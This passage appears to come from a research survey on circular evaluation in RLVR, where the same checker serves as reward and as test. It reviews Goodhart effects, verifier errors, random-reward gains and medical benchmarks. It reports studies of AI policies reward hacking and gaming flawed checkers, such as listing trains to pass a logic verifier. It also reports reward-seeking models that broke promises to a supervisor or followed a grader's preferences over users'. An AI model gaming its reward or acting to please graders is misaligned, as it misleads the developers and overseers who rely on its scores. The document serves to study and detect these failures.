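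With judges, the overlap may be accidental. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating written reports, warns that circular judgments can arise when a system and its evaluator use the same model or a similar prompt. Dietz and colleagues add that judges tend to favour text from their own model family. They caution that reserving one family for evaluation may not be enough, because different companies' models learn from overlapping data.

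The circularity in the last row of the table, where the two scorers are different but related, is the hardest to remove. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) measured its effects in machine translation. The paper uses "metric interference" to mean tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones. A metric's score ordinarily depends on the source text, the translation and perhaps a reference. Under interference, the translation also depends on the metric, so the score partly reflects the metric's own influence on the translation.

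In one experiment by Pombal and colleagues, a system generated 20 candidate translations from English into Chinese and used COMET, a neural metric, to choose among them. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. Choosing with BLEURT, another neural metric, also distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF, a metric that counts matching characters, though less strongly. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to the high correlation between the two neural metrics, which have similar training data and designs. They conclude that a related metric is potentially as misleading as the original. That seems a little strong given the weaker distortion, but the finding does undermine the common practice of switching to one related metric for the final test. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a more cautious design,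 with one metric for selection, five others for evaluation, and human ratings for one language pair.

Pombal and colleagues expect interference to be weaker when a metric is used to train the model than when it is used to choose among finished translations. They tested this by using metrics to filter training data and found less disagreement between metrics than when the system chose among candidates. RLVR also uses the scorer in training, but it repeatedly scores the policy's own responses, so the filtering result may understate interference in RLVR.

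### Contamination, overfitting, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Contamination means that information about the test items has reached training. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that measures reward hacking by agents, lists three routes: samples from a common source in both the training and test sets, test samples that nearly duplicate training samples, and repeated queries to the same held-out set. The third route resembles circularity because information about the test reaches training through scores. A developer who tries hundreds of variants and keeps the best one gradually fits the model to that test set. Testing on fresh questions would reveal this problem but not an error in the checker, which would grade the new questions in the same way.

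Ordinary overfitting makes scores lower on held-out items than on training items. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports such a gap in average reward, but both averages come from the same reward function. A policy that had learned to trigger an error in that function could do so on held-out problems too, and the gap might then be small. A small gap is therefore very weak evidence against circularity, although it is good evidence against memorisation.

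Reward hacking, or exploitation, is something a policy does, while circularity is a property of how a developer measures the policy. Either can occur without the other. The summarisation model that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE exploited its reward, and human readers caught this because their ratings did not depend on ROUGE. If a policy learns real arithmetic from a checker and the same checker then grades it, its score is circular even though the policy has not exploited the checker.

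Goodhart's law explains why exploitation is likely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reformulated and Marilyn Strathern popularised. Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The target is whatever people optimise, which in RLVR is the reward.

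Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms, all of which can affect a checker:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a proxy also selects for its noise. The best-scoring of 50 saved versions of a policy probably owes part of its lead to lucky errors.
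- *Extremal*: optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A policy may start writing responses unlike any in the checker's audit.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may go along with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better.
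- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own goals manipulates the proxy. The same paper did not expect to observe this, because its models were too weak to carry out such strategies.

The amount of damage depends on the errors in the reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the law can become strong, so that among the highest-scoring options, a higher score goes with a worse result. These results do not transfer directly to a checker that returns only 0 or 1, since its reward has no extreme values. For such a checker, the damage depends on how many accepted responses are wrong and whether training increases that number.

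The categories overlap somewhat. *On Goodhart's law* counts overfitting as an instance of the law, while Dietz and colleagues list circularity, leaked test sets and Goodhart-style overfitting as separate problems. Separating circularity from Goodhart's law is useful here because the law concerns the relation between the reward and the target, and would apply even if nobody evaluated the policy, while circularity affects whether an evaluation would reveal the damage.

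### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on a shared score has three premises:

1. Training raises the reward by any available route.
2. The checker differs from the target.
3. The evaluation repeats that difference.

It follows that a higher score does not, on its own, show progress on the target.

The first premise is roughly right, because the GRPO update treats a false acceptance exactly like a success. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a model to rewrite search queries, partly against a rubric, and say that the rubric's score is "guaranteed to rise" and so is uninformative by itself. That is too strong, because training can fail. Training can also reinforce only the responses that the policy actually produces, so an error in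 the reward function cannot raise the score if the policy never triggers it.

Even rare checker errors can come up many times in a large run, though. If one response in 10,000 triggered a false acceptance, a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with more than five million responses, would contain about 500. These errors would also strongly affect training on hard questions, because when a checker accepts only one response in a group of 16, that response has an advantage of +3.87. On questions that the policy cannot yet solve, the only accepted responses are false acceptances, so training pushes hard towards them. For this reason, Wan and colleagues consider good average accuracy enough for a scorer that ranks finished policies that never trained against it, but require a reward to have no region of errors that training can find and exploit.

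Audits support the second premise for most checkers, but how far training can raise the score without real progress depends on the direction of the errors. If a checker never accepts a wrong response, its score is p(1 − r), which cannot exceed the true success rate p. Training could still raise the score without real progress by teaching the policy to write answers in a form that the checker recognises. This could add at most p × r, or 5 points for a policy that is right half the time and a checker that rejects 10% of right answers. Mathematics checkers err mainly by rejecting right answers, so a large gain in mathematics is much stronger evidence of real progress than a large gain in ROUGE. This holds only if the checker still rarely accepts wrong responses from the trained policy, which an audit of another model's responses cannot establish.

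The second premise is false in some cases. Suppose the target is a formal proof of a particular theorem, someone has stated the theorem correctly, and a sound proof checker accepts the policy's proof. Then the policy has met the target. Using the same program for both reward and evaluation is harmless here, because T, R and E agree on every response and so there are no errors to overlap.

That defence holds only if the formal statement is correct, and some Lean benchmarks contain faulty ones. Wan and colleagues make the same point about robots, arguing that formal checks give strong guarantees only where the formal condition represents the task. The reward may also include more than the proof checker's verdict. In *Automating Formal Verification*, the reward function gave partial credit for output that compiled but did not pass verification. The paper accordingly says that its reward curves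 measure optimisation of the verifier pipeline, and not necessarily progress on the original tasks. A developer relying on this defence would have to report the share of fully verified proofs instead of the average reward.

The third premise holds fully when the same code grades similar items, and only partly when the scorers are related metrics like COMET and BLEURT. It fails if the second scorer's errors are unrelated to the first's, or if the test items don't trigger the bugs that the policy exploited in training.

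Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the score is compatible with no progress. Whether false acceptances are a plausible explanation for the gain depends on how easily the policy could have found enough of them. This is implausible for a large gain on competition problems with numerical answers, but quite plausible when the judge accepts a third of wrong responses.

A student who practises algebra before an algebra exam isn't cheating, and Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) likewise consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, to use knowledge of the test task in training. But their paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, shows that this distorts comparisons between models. Among 56 language models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same training compute by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of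 knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same additional practice on similar tasks, they found no significant difference between the two groups.

The advantage did not seem to come from memorised questions. On two other benchmarks, newer models showed signs of the same unfair advantage only after the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. This is the overlap in task templates listed in the table above.

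The objection refutes the claim that a policy trained on a task has learned nothing, but it does not address errors in the checker. Practising algebra makes a student better at it, but a student who practises with a faulty answer key may learn its mistakes, and an exam marked with the same key will not reveal them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model equal practice, but that would not solve this problem, because every model would have the same opportunity to learn the mistakes.

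A shared score is also useful for detecting a failure to learn. Despite their remark about guaranteed gains, Bansal and colleagues report one such failure. One version of their reward was 1 if an answer appeared in the top ten search results and 0 otherwise, and one of their tests measured the same thing on held-out questions. The trained model succeeded on 80.8% of them, compared with 80.6% for a model that had only seen a few examples in its prompt and 83.3% for searching with the original question. This training clearly had not helped, probably because only 6.5% of the response groups contained any variation in reward for the policy to learn from.

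In principle, the score could stay flat while the policy improves. If true success rose from 40% to 60% while false rejection rose from 10% to 38%, the score would stay at about 39%. But training discourages such a rise in false rejection, because it rewards answers in the forms that the checker accepts. The training checker may even be better than an unfamiliar one for finding out whether a run is working at all, since an unfamiliar checker might reject correct answers for their format. Developers can therefore treat a flat shared score as good evidence that training has failed, although a rising one leaves open what the policy has learned.

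### Whether rewards and evaluations should merge

Prime Intellect argues for one common environment largely because of such practical benefits. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), its technical report on the model of that name, says that the same code for running tasks and scoring responses can serve both training and evaluation, "ensuring consistency across deployment settings". The company also uses this code to run evaluations during training, so it can notice a failing run early.

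Gehrmann argues that researchers who build reward models and those who build evaluation metrics should share methods for collecting human judgments, finding biases and testing scorers, but that the two fields should not "collapse into one field". As evidence that methods could transfer, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. On Chinese-to-English, it scored 59% to GPT-4o's 77%. The experiment therefore shows that reward researchers had overlooked a useful tool, but not that the older metric is better overall.

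Gehrmann has two main reasons for keeping the fields apart. The first is Goodhart's law. Even a good scorer is only a proxy, and will diverge from human preferences on unusual inputs. The second is the risk of a monoculture, in which every developer optimises for the same few benchmarks. Metrics and reward models also serve somewhat different purposes. A metric should measure a narrow quality by a public definition so that organisations can compare results, while a reward model has to cover many tasks and reflect one developer's policies on matters such as refusing requests.

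Gehrmann excludes verifiable rewards from the paper's scope, partly because matching answers is simpler than modelling preferences. The first reason still applies to verifiable rewards, because it requires only that the scorer be an imperfect proxy. The checker in the worked example could be a program with fixed rules.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Most of the savings Prime Intellect describes come from reusing an environment's tasks and harness. For the final test, a developer can keep the harness, which prevents irrelevant differences in format, and replace only the scorer. Reusing the scorer as well is convenient for monitoring a run, but it is what makes a reported gain circular.

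*RLVE* (2025) built 400 training environments that generate new problems automatically and check the answers by program. Held-out problems would have been easy to produce, but they would have come from the same templates and checkers. The paper instead reports an average gain of 3.37 points on six reasoning benchmarks outside these environments, compared with 0.49 points from continuing the model's original training with over three times as much compute. If those benchmarks also grade only final answers, they still share that criterion with the reward, but the gain does show that the policy learned more than the quirks of the 400 generators.

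## What happens to scores when training optimises the checker

Researchers can train a policy against one checker and score it with another to find out how much of a rising score is real progress. Instruction following suits this test because new constraints are easy to write and a short program can check each one.

### Constraints inside and outside the training set

Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3's training data around three benchmarks, including IFEval, which adds constraints to ordinary requests. IFEval has 25 constraint templates, such as a maximum number of sentences or a list of words to include. A short Python function checks each constraint and nothing else about the response. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

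Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had fitted their models to those 25 templates. They wrote 58 new constraint types, each with its own checking function, and attached them to unreleased user prompts to make a 300-prompt benchmark called IFBench. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

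Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench, so low scores alone are weak evidence of overfitting. The effect of training on IFEval and IFBench scores is more informative. The team trained several models with GRPO on requests with IFEval's constraints and 29 further types written for training. None of IFBench's 58 types appeared in the training data. The reward added up the constraints that a response met.

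| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before its own RLVR stage | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

IFBench scores rose by 15 to 28 points. They should have barely moved if the policies had only learned the quirks of the training functions, so a good part of the gain reflects a general skill. But the transfer is far from complete. Training removed 59% of the Tülu model's failures on IFEval and only 26% on IFBench. Some of that difference must come from IFBench being harder, but a score of 92 on IFEval is still a poor guide to how well a model follows a constraint it has not practised.

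The skill carried over better when training prompts had up to five or six constraints than when they had fewer, even though IFEval never combines more than three and IFBench never more than two. A larger variety of constraint types also helped. IFEval scores were lower when the numbers in the training constraints came from a different range than those in the test, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. A wider training range that included the test range did as well as a matching one, and often better.

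Two of the team's comparisons would have misled a developer who looked only at IFEval. One compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. With the same prompts, checking functions and starting model, GRPO led by 10.0 points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench. The other compared two versions of Qwen2.5 as starting points. After training, the instruction-tuned version scored slightly higher than the raw version on IFEval (89.1 to 87.8) but much lower on IFBench (45.9 to 53.7). The raw version also used a prompt format that encouraged reasoning, which may explain some of its lead on IFBench.

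Like IFEval's functions, those in IFBench do not check whether a response answers the request. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge rates responses to general requests, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one case, the trained policy responded to a question about flower prices with a string of the required keywords in bold. GPT-4.1, shown the IFEval and IFBench prompts without their constraints, also rated the responses lower after training than before. A developer who used only IFEval and IFBench would have seen large gains on both and missed this decline.

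Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the omission by adding a general reward model. A response that met at least some of its constraints earned a bonus if its reward model score was also high, and a deduction if not. This brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, with IFEval at 86.1 and IFBench at 30. They describe the instruction-following scores as slightly lower, but the gain on IFBench shrank by more than three quarters. That run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 for other typical runs, so shorter training may account for part of the loss.

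### Changing which criteria the reward contains

The decline on AlpacaEval came from a criterion that the reward left out. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) varied the criteria directly. They divided constraints into hard ones that code can check, such as length, format and keywords, and soft ones that require judgment, such as style. Their training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints are soft. In the full method, code checks the hard constraints, the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges the soft ones, and the reward is the average of the two verdicts.

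The team then trained the same early version of Tülu 3 with parts of the reward removed. IFEval here counts a prompt as passed only if the response meets all the prompt's constraints. The CFBench benchmark covers a much broader range of constraint types.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
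| Judge for soft constraints, nothing for hard ones | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, nothing for soft ones | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Removing the code checks left the hard constraints unrewarded and cut the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.2. CFBench moved from 72.0 to 73.0, a difference too small to mean much. When the judge checked the hard constraints instead, the IFEval score was 81.7. So about 2.8 of the 8.3 points lost came from replacing code with a judge, and the other 5.5 came from dropping the criteria that IFEval tests.

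The last row shows circularity through shared criteria. Training on code checks alone raised the IFEval score by 6.3 points and lowered the CFBench score by 4. A developer who also tested only with code checks would have reported an improvement and missed the decline on CFBench, the broader test.

The full method also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas the score fell in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment. Some of the soft constraints are about content, which may have kept the policy answering the question. But the two teams started from different versions of Tülu 3, and Peng and colleagues' version had much more room to improve.

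*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 16,000 queries, drawn partly from the data of MulDimIF, another instruction-following benchmark, and used the same judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, in training and evaluation. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 49.1 points on MulDimIF, but only 12.4 on IFEval and 6.6 on IFBench. The larger gain on MulDimIF could come from training on similar data rather than from the judge's errors, although the results look like a clear case of circularity.

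A comparison in the same paper suggests otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also trained the Llama model to imitate GPT-5's responses to the training queries. This training used no reward, so the model could not learn the judge's errors from its verdicts. It still gained 31.1 points on MulDimIF, along with 1.8 on IFEval and 1.0 on IFBench. Most of the reward-trained model's gain on MulDimIF therefore probably comes from practice with that benchmark's kind of task. The remaining 18 points could come from better learning, exploitation of the judge, or both, and the experiment cannot separate them.

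### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Experiments with real benchmarks rarely have a perfect scorer to compare the checker with. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training policies on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose exact answers a program can compute. They added one kind of error at a time to the checker that supplied the reward, and tracked true accuracy separately.

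A checker's errors can be random or systematic. A random error has the same chance of affecting every right response, or every wrong one. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the response, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a property, but it can't influence random errors. The table gives the two models' accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, their accuracy was 20.6% and 16.2%.

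| Error in the training checker | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
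| Accepts any response with a word linked to code | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors in the checker mostly slowed learning, but OLMo ended 13.5 points below the clean run when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false rejections did little lasting harm, because the reward trains a policy to avoid whatever causes them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its progress was only delayed.

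Systematic false acceptances were far more damaging. When the researchers deliberately built a checker that accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. From then on it accepted almost everything, so rewards no longer differed within groups of responses, which left nothing to learn from. Circular evaluation with the same checker would also have given a success rate close to 100% for policies that were right between 51% and 69% of the time.

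Random errors make a shared score understate the gain from training, whereas errors that the policy can learn to trigger can make it overstate the gain. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct answer and a random half of wrong ones, and that training cannot change those rates. Its Youden index stays at 0.5, and Qwen's real rise from 20.6% to 82.2% would appear as a rise from 60% to 91%. The starting score would be much too high, and the reported gain would be half the real one.

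Whether such an error leads to a plateau or a collapse depends on what else comes with the trigger. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern t. It is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the responses containing the pattern:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain the pattern, and A* is the advantage computed from true correctness. In a group of eight responses of which three are right, each right response has a true advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. If the pattern appears in two right responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77)/3, or about +0.60. If it appears in one right response and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is about −0.26.

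Rewarding a common pattern with a positive value tends to produce a plateau. The policy adds the pattern to reasoning that is mostly sound, the reward reaches its maximum, and improvement stops. Rewarding a common pattern with a negative value tends to produce a collapse, because it reinforces a habit that interferes with the task. For example, rewarding the word linked to code led the policies to write out a program and then invent its output. Rare patterns with a negative value usually faded before they could do damage. This general tendency appeared across roughly 60 short phrases, each with its own training run.

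These results limit what a developer can learn from auditing a checker before training. Rad and colleagues predict that accuracy improves whenever the Youden index is above zero, but this assumes that the checker's error rates stay fixed. In the arithmetic runs the error rates changed, and a policy could collapse even when the initial false acceptance rate was very low. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the checker accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. The checker then made strictly fewer errors at the start, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

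The triggers were artificial and the task simple, so the size of the damage will not carry over to other settings. The pattern seems fairly robust, however, since it held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. The policies no longer exploited the code-related word when it earned a false acceptance only half of the time.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one study they review, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Random errors can still be harmful, since a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were reversed.

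A policy can also exploit errors that nobody planted. The survey describes ten training runs against a judge on the MATH dataset. The policy collapsed in five of them, mostly onto a single degenerate response that the judge accepted. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the reward from a fine-tuned judge diverged from true accuracy after about 450 steps.

### Two imperfect checkers with different outcomes

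False acceptances already present in a widely used checker do not necessarily become a serious problem. Zhang audited the MBPP programming tests and found that many accepted programs failed extra tests. In a controlled comparison, Zhang also trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one with MBPP's original tests as the reward and the other with the extra tests. Each version had five runs of 400 steps on the same 250 tasks. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both versions on 292 held-out tasks.

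The leaky original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the extra tests did. On the held-out tasks, the model trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower than the model trained on the extra tests, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. The additional reward therefore did not correspond to any additional ability, but it did no measurable harm either. The loss was well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable. Both models improved on the starting model by 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark.

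Exploitation that grew during training does not appear to explain the 8.37 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was about 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the noise. The share did not grow when Zhang extended the training to 800 steps. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick.

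The leaky tests therefore seem to have inflated scores throughout, but not the gain from training. A developer who used them for both reward and evaluation would have overstated how often the model wrote correct programs but, despite the circularity, would have been roughly right about how much training had helped. The study covers only small models and short runs, and its design cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than 1.5 points.

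In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests. All of the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that were at least suspect, which could have damaged training.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with an inductive-logic checker. Its puzzles describe the cars of several toy trains, label each train eastbound or westbound, and ask for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the response gives every train the right label, so a response can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one, without stating any rule.

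The stricter checker renames the trains and cars before it tests the response. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names no longer matches anything. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with each checker as the reward, and recorded both scores throughout.

When the usual checker was the reward, its score and the stricter checker's score rose together until about step 250. The usual checker's score then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the stricter checker was the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Since the two runs differed only in the reward, this is good evidence that the choice of reward caused the gap, though there was only one run of each kind. The stricter score did not fall in the first run, so that run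 does not show what Moya and colleagues call the signature of reward hacking, in which reward rises while correctness declines.

This is the clearest result outside the artificial arithmetic showing that scores can rise on a checker used for both training and evaluation without rising on a better one. A developer who relied on the usual checker would have seen steady improvement throughout the second half of training. Testing on new puzzles would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut works on them too.

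The shortcut can also reverse a ranking. Helff and colleagues tested released models on the same kind of puzzle. Under the stricter checker, GPT-5 solved 50% of the 250 hardest puzzles and the much smaller GPT-5 nano solved 3%. But GPT-5 nano also gave 184 answers that passed only the usual checker, compared with one from GPT-5, so under the usual checker GPT-5 nano scores about 77% and GPT-5 about 50%.

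The paper attributes such shortcuts to RLVR because it found none in GPT-4o and other models presumed to have been trained without it. This comparison is less convincing than the controlled runs because OpenAI does not publish full details of its training. Two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts, but a later version of the larger one, which had more RLVR, produced 13 in 1,000 puzzles.

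The results probably differ from those on MBPP because the wrong programs varied from task to task, while listing the trains works on every puzzle, so one habit could earn reward across the whole training set. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and the logic model was also several times larger.

### Gains from random rewards

A dispute about random rewards has cast doubt on an assumption behind all these comparisons, that a policy improves because of the information in its reward. A random reward has a Youden index of 0, so training on it should teach the policy nothing useful. According to Gupta and Joshi, however, Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

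The effect did not transfer well. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse. Even for the Qwen model, the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model. Researchers have offered three explanations:

- **Clipping.** Shao and colleagues point to the step in the algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. They argue that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, even when the rewards are random. For this model, one such habit is reasoning in the style of computer code.
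- **Contamination.** Wu and colleagues showed the model 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, and it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** Chen and colleagues calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal. They report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family too, and attribute them to how strong the model already is.

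Contamination is consistent with the gains disappearing on AIME 2025 and with the difference between model families. It does not by itself explain how a random reward would bring out memorised answers, so something like the clipping account may also be needed. Chen and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with any explanation specific to Qwen. The three teams used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

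Whichever explanation is right, circularity did not cause the 21.4-point gain. A random reward does not depend on the response, so it cannot share errors with the program that scores MATH-500 or teach a policy to trigger them. A gain after RLVR may therefore have little to do with the checker. For this model on this benchmark, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

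That is a problem for much of the literature, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. It matters less for the experiments above. Egashira and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and saw the same pattern in OLMo, Helff and colleagues trained only OLMo, and Pyatkin and colleagues wrote constraints that no earlier model could have been trained on.

### Whether training makes models side with their grader

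The policies in these experiments could exploit a checker without representing it. A more capable model might instead learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

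When the grader rewards what the developer wants, ordinary tests cannot detect which of the two a model is aiming to satisfy, because both aims lead to the same behaviour. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore put the two in conflict by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. If the two copies behave differently, the documents must have caused the difference.

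The grader's preference could have been stated in the prompt, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 identified the contrast between user and grader as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. It might have chosen that style because it expected the evaluators to reward it.

The team applied the method to checkpoints without safety training, saved at different stages of OpenAI's o3 training run. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor something and can complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

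| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards task completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the main change was that promise-breaking almost stopped when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they mention honesty so often.

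A second experiment makes it less likely that late checkpoints are merely better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues used harmless preferences about coding style, such as double quotation marks, in 14 coding tests. When the documents described a conflict between the preferences of the grader and those of users or developers, later checkpoints increasingly tended to follow the grader. When the conflict was between two other parties, the results changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied widely between tests. Deliberately training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

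The study does not show that any reported score was circular, because it does not compare a training score with a separate measure of the same skill. It also concerns models that OpenAI had not yet given safety training. It does, however, give a reason to be cautious about switching scorers as a remedy. A new checker detects a policy that has learned the old checker's errors, as the stricter logic checker did, but it may be less effective against a policy that can work out what the new checker rewards. Højmark and colleagues raise the same concern about alignment evaluations, where a reward-seeking model could score well and still behave badly once no grader is present.

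## What rules can and cannot check in medicine

A program can tell whether a model chose the right exam answer or calculated a dose correctly, but most medical work has no answer key, and a program can rarely tell whether advice to a patient was sound. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 open medical benchmarks and classes 17 of them as "verifiable", meaning that a program can compare the answer with a key. The other 13 are open-ended and mostly rely on language models as judges. One of these benchmarks, HealthBench, scores conversations against rubrics written by physicians.

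The team packaged the benchmarks so that training programs can load them, and marked eight as suitable for training because they have separate training and test questions. Four (MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedCalc-Bench) have fixed options or calculated answers. The other four require free text, such as a diagnosis or a reply to a patient.

### Medical tasks sorted by what a rule can decide

| Task | Rule | What it captures | What it misses |
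|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | Compare the chosen option with the key | Whether the model picked the right option | Whether it could have found the answer without the options |
| Dose or risk-score calculation | Exact match, or a number within a tolerance | Formula and arithmetic | Whether the patient needed this calculation |
| Extraction from records | Compare values, dates and patient identifiers | Wrong values, wrong patient | Errors in the record, and which facts matter |
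| Named diagnosis | Match the name to the confirmed diagnosis | Whether the right name appears | Synonyms, vague names, the evidence for the diagnosis |
| Free-text advice | Count words shared with a reference text | Similar wording | Meaning, omissions, safety |
| Multi-step care | Score the final action, less a cost per step | Whether the action suits the patient's condition | Whether the agent had grounds for it |

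Even multiple-choice questions need a fairly elaborate checker. In early tests, Warner and colleagues found that models lost marks when they gave right answers in an unexpected format, and that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a letter. Their checker now accepts the letter, the text of the option, or both. It still rejects some right answers that appear in the middle of a paragraph, and the team expects reinforcement learning may expose other gaps.

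The questions can be faulty too. A practising physician reviewed samples from four of the benchmarks and found many questions that nobody could answer as written, often because an image or a unit was missing. One MedMCQA question about the angle of a dental blade had options that read only "A", "B", "C" and "D". A checker rewards whichever letter the answer key gives, so training on such a question reinforces a guess.

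The answer options can also affect the score. On M-ARC, a set of 100 difficult questions, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points between runs with shuffled options, but by only 2 points between runs with a fixed order. Doctors do not get a list of options with each patient, so some of what this format measures has no counterpart in a clinic.

Rules are better suited to checking calculations. The answers in MedCalc-Bench are results such as a clinical risk score or a date. Decimals count as correct if they are within 5% of the reference, while dates and whole-number scores must match exactly. Since the question specifies what to calculate, the rule cannot test whether a model would have chosen that calculation for the patient without being told.

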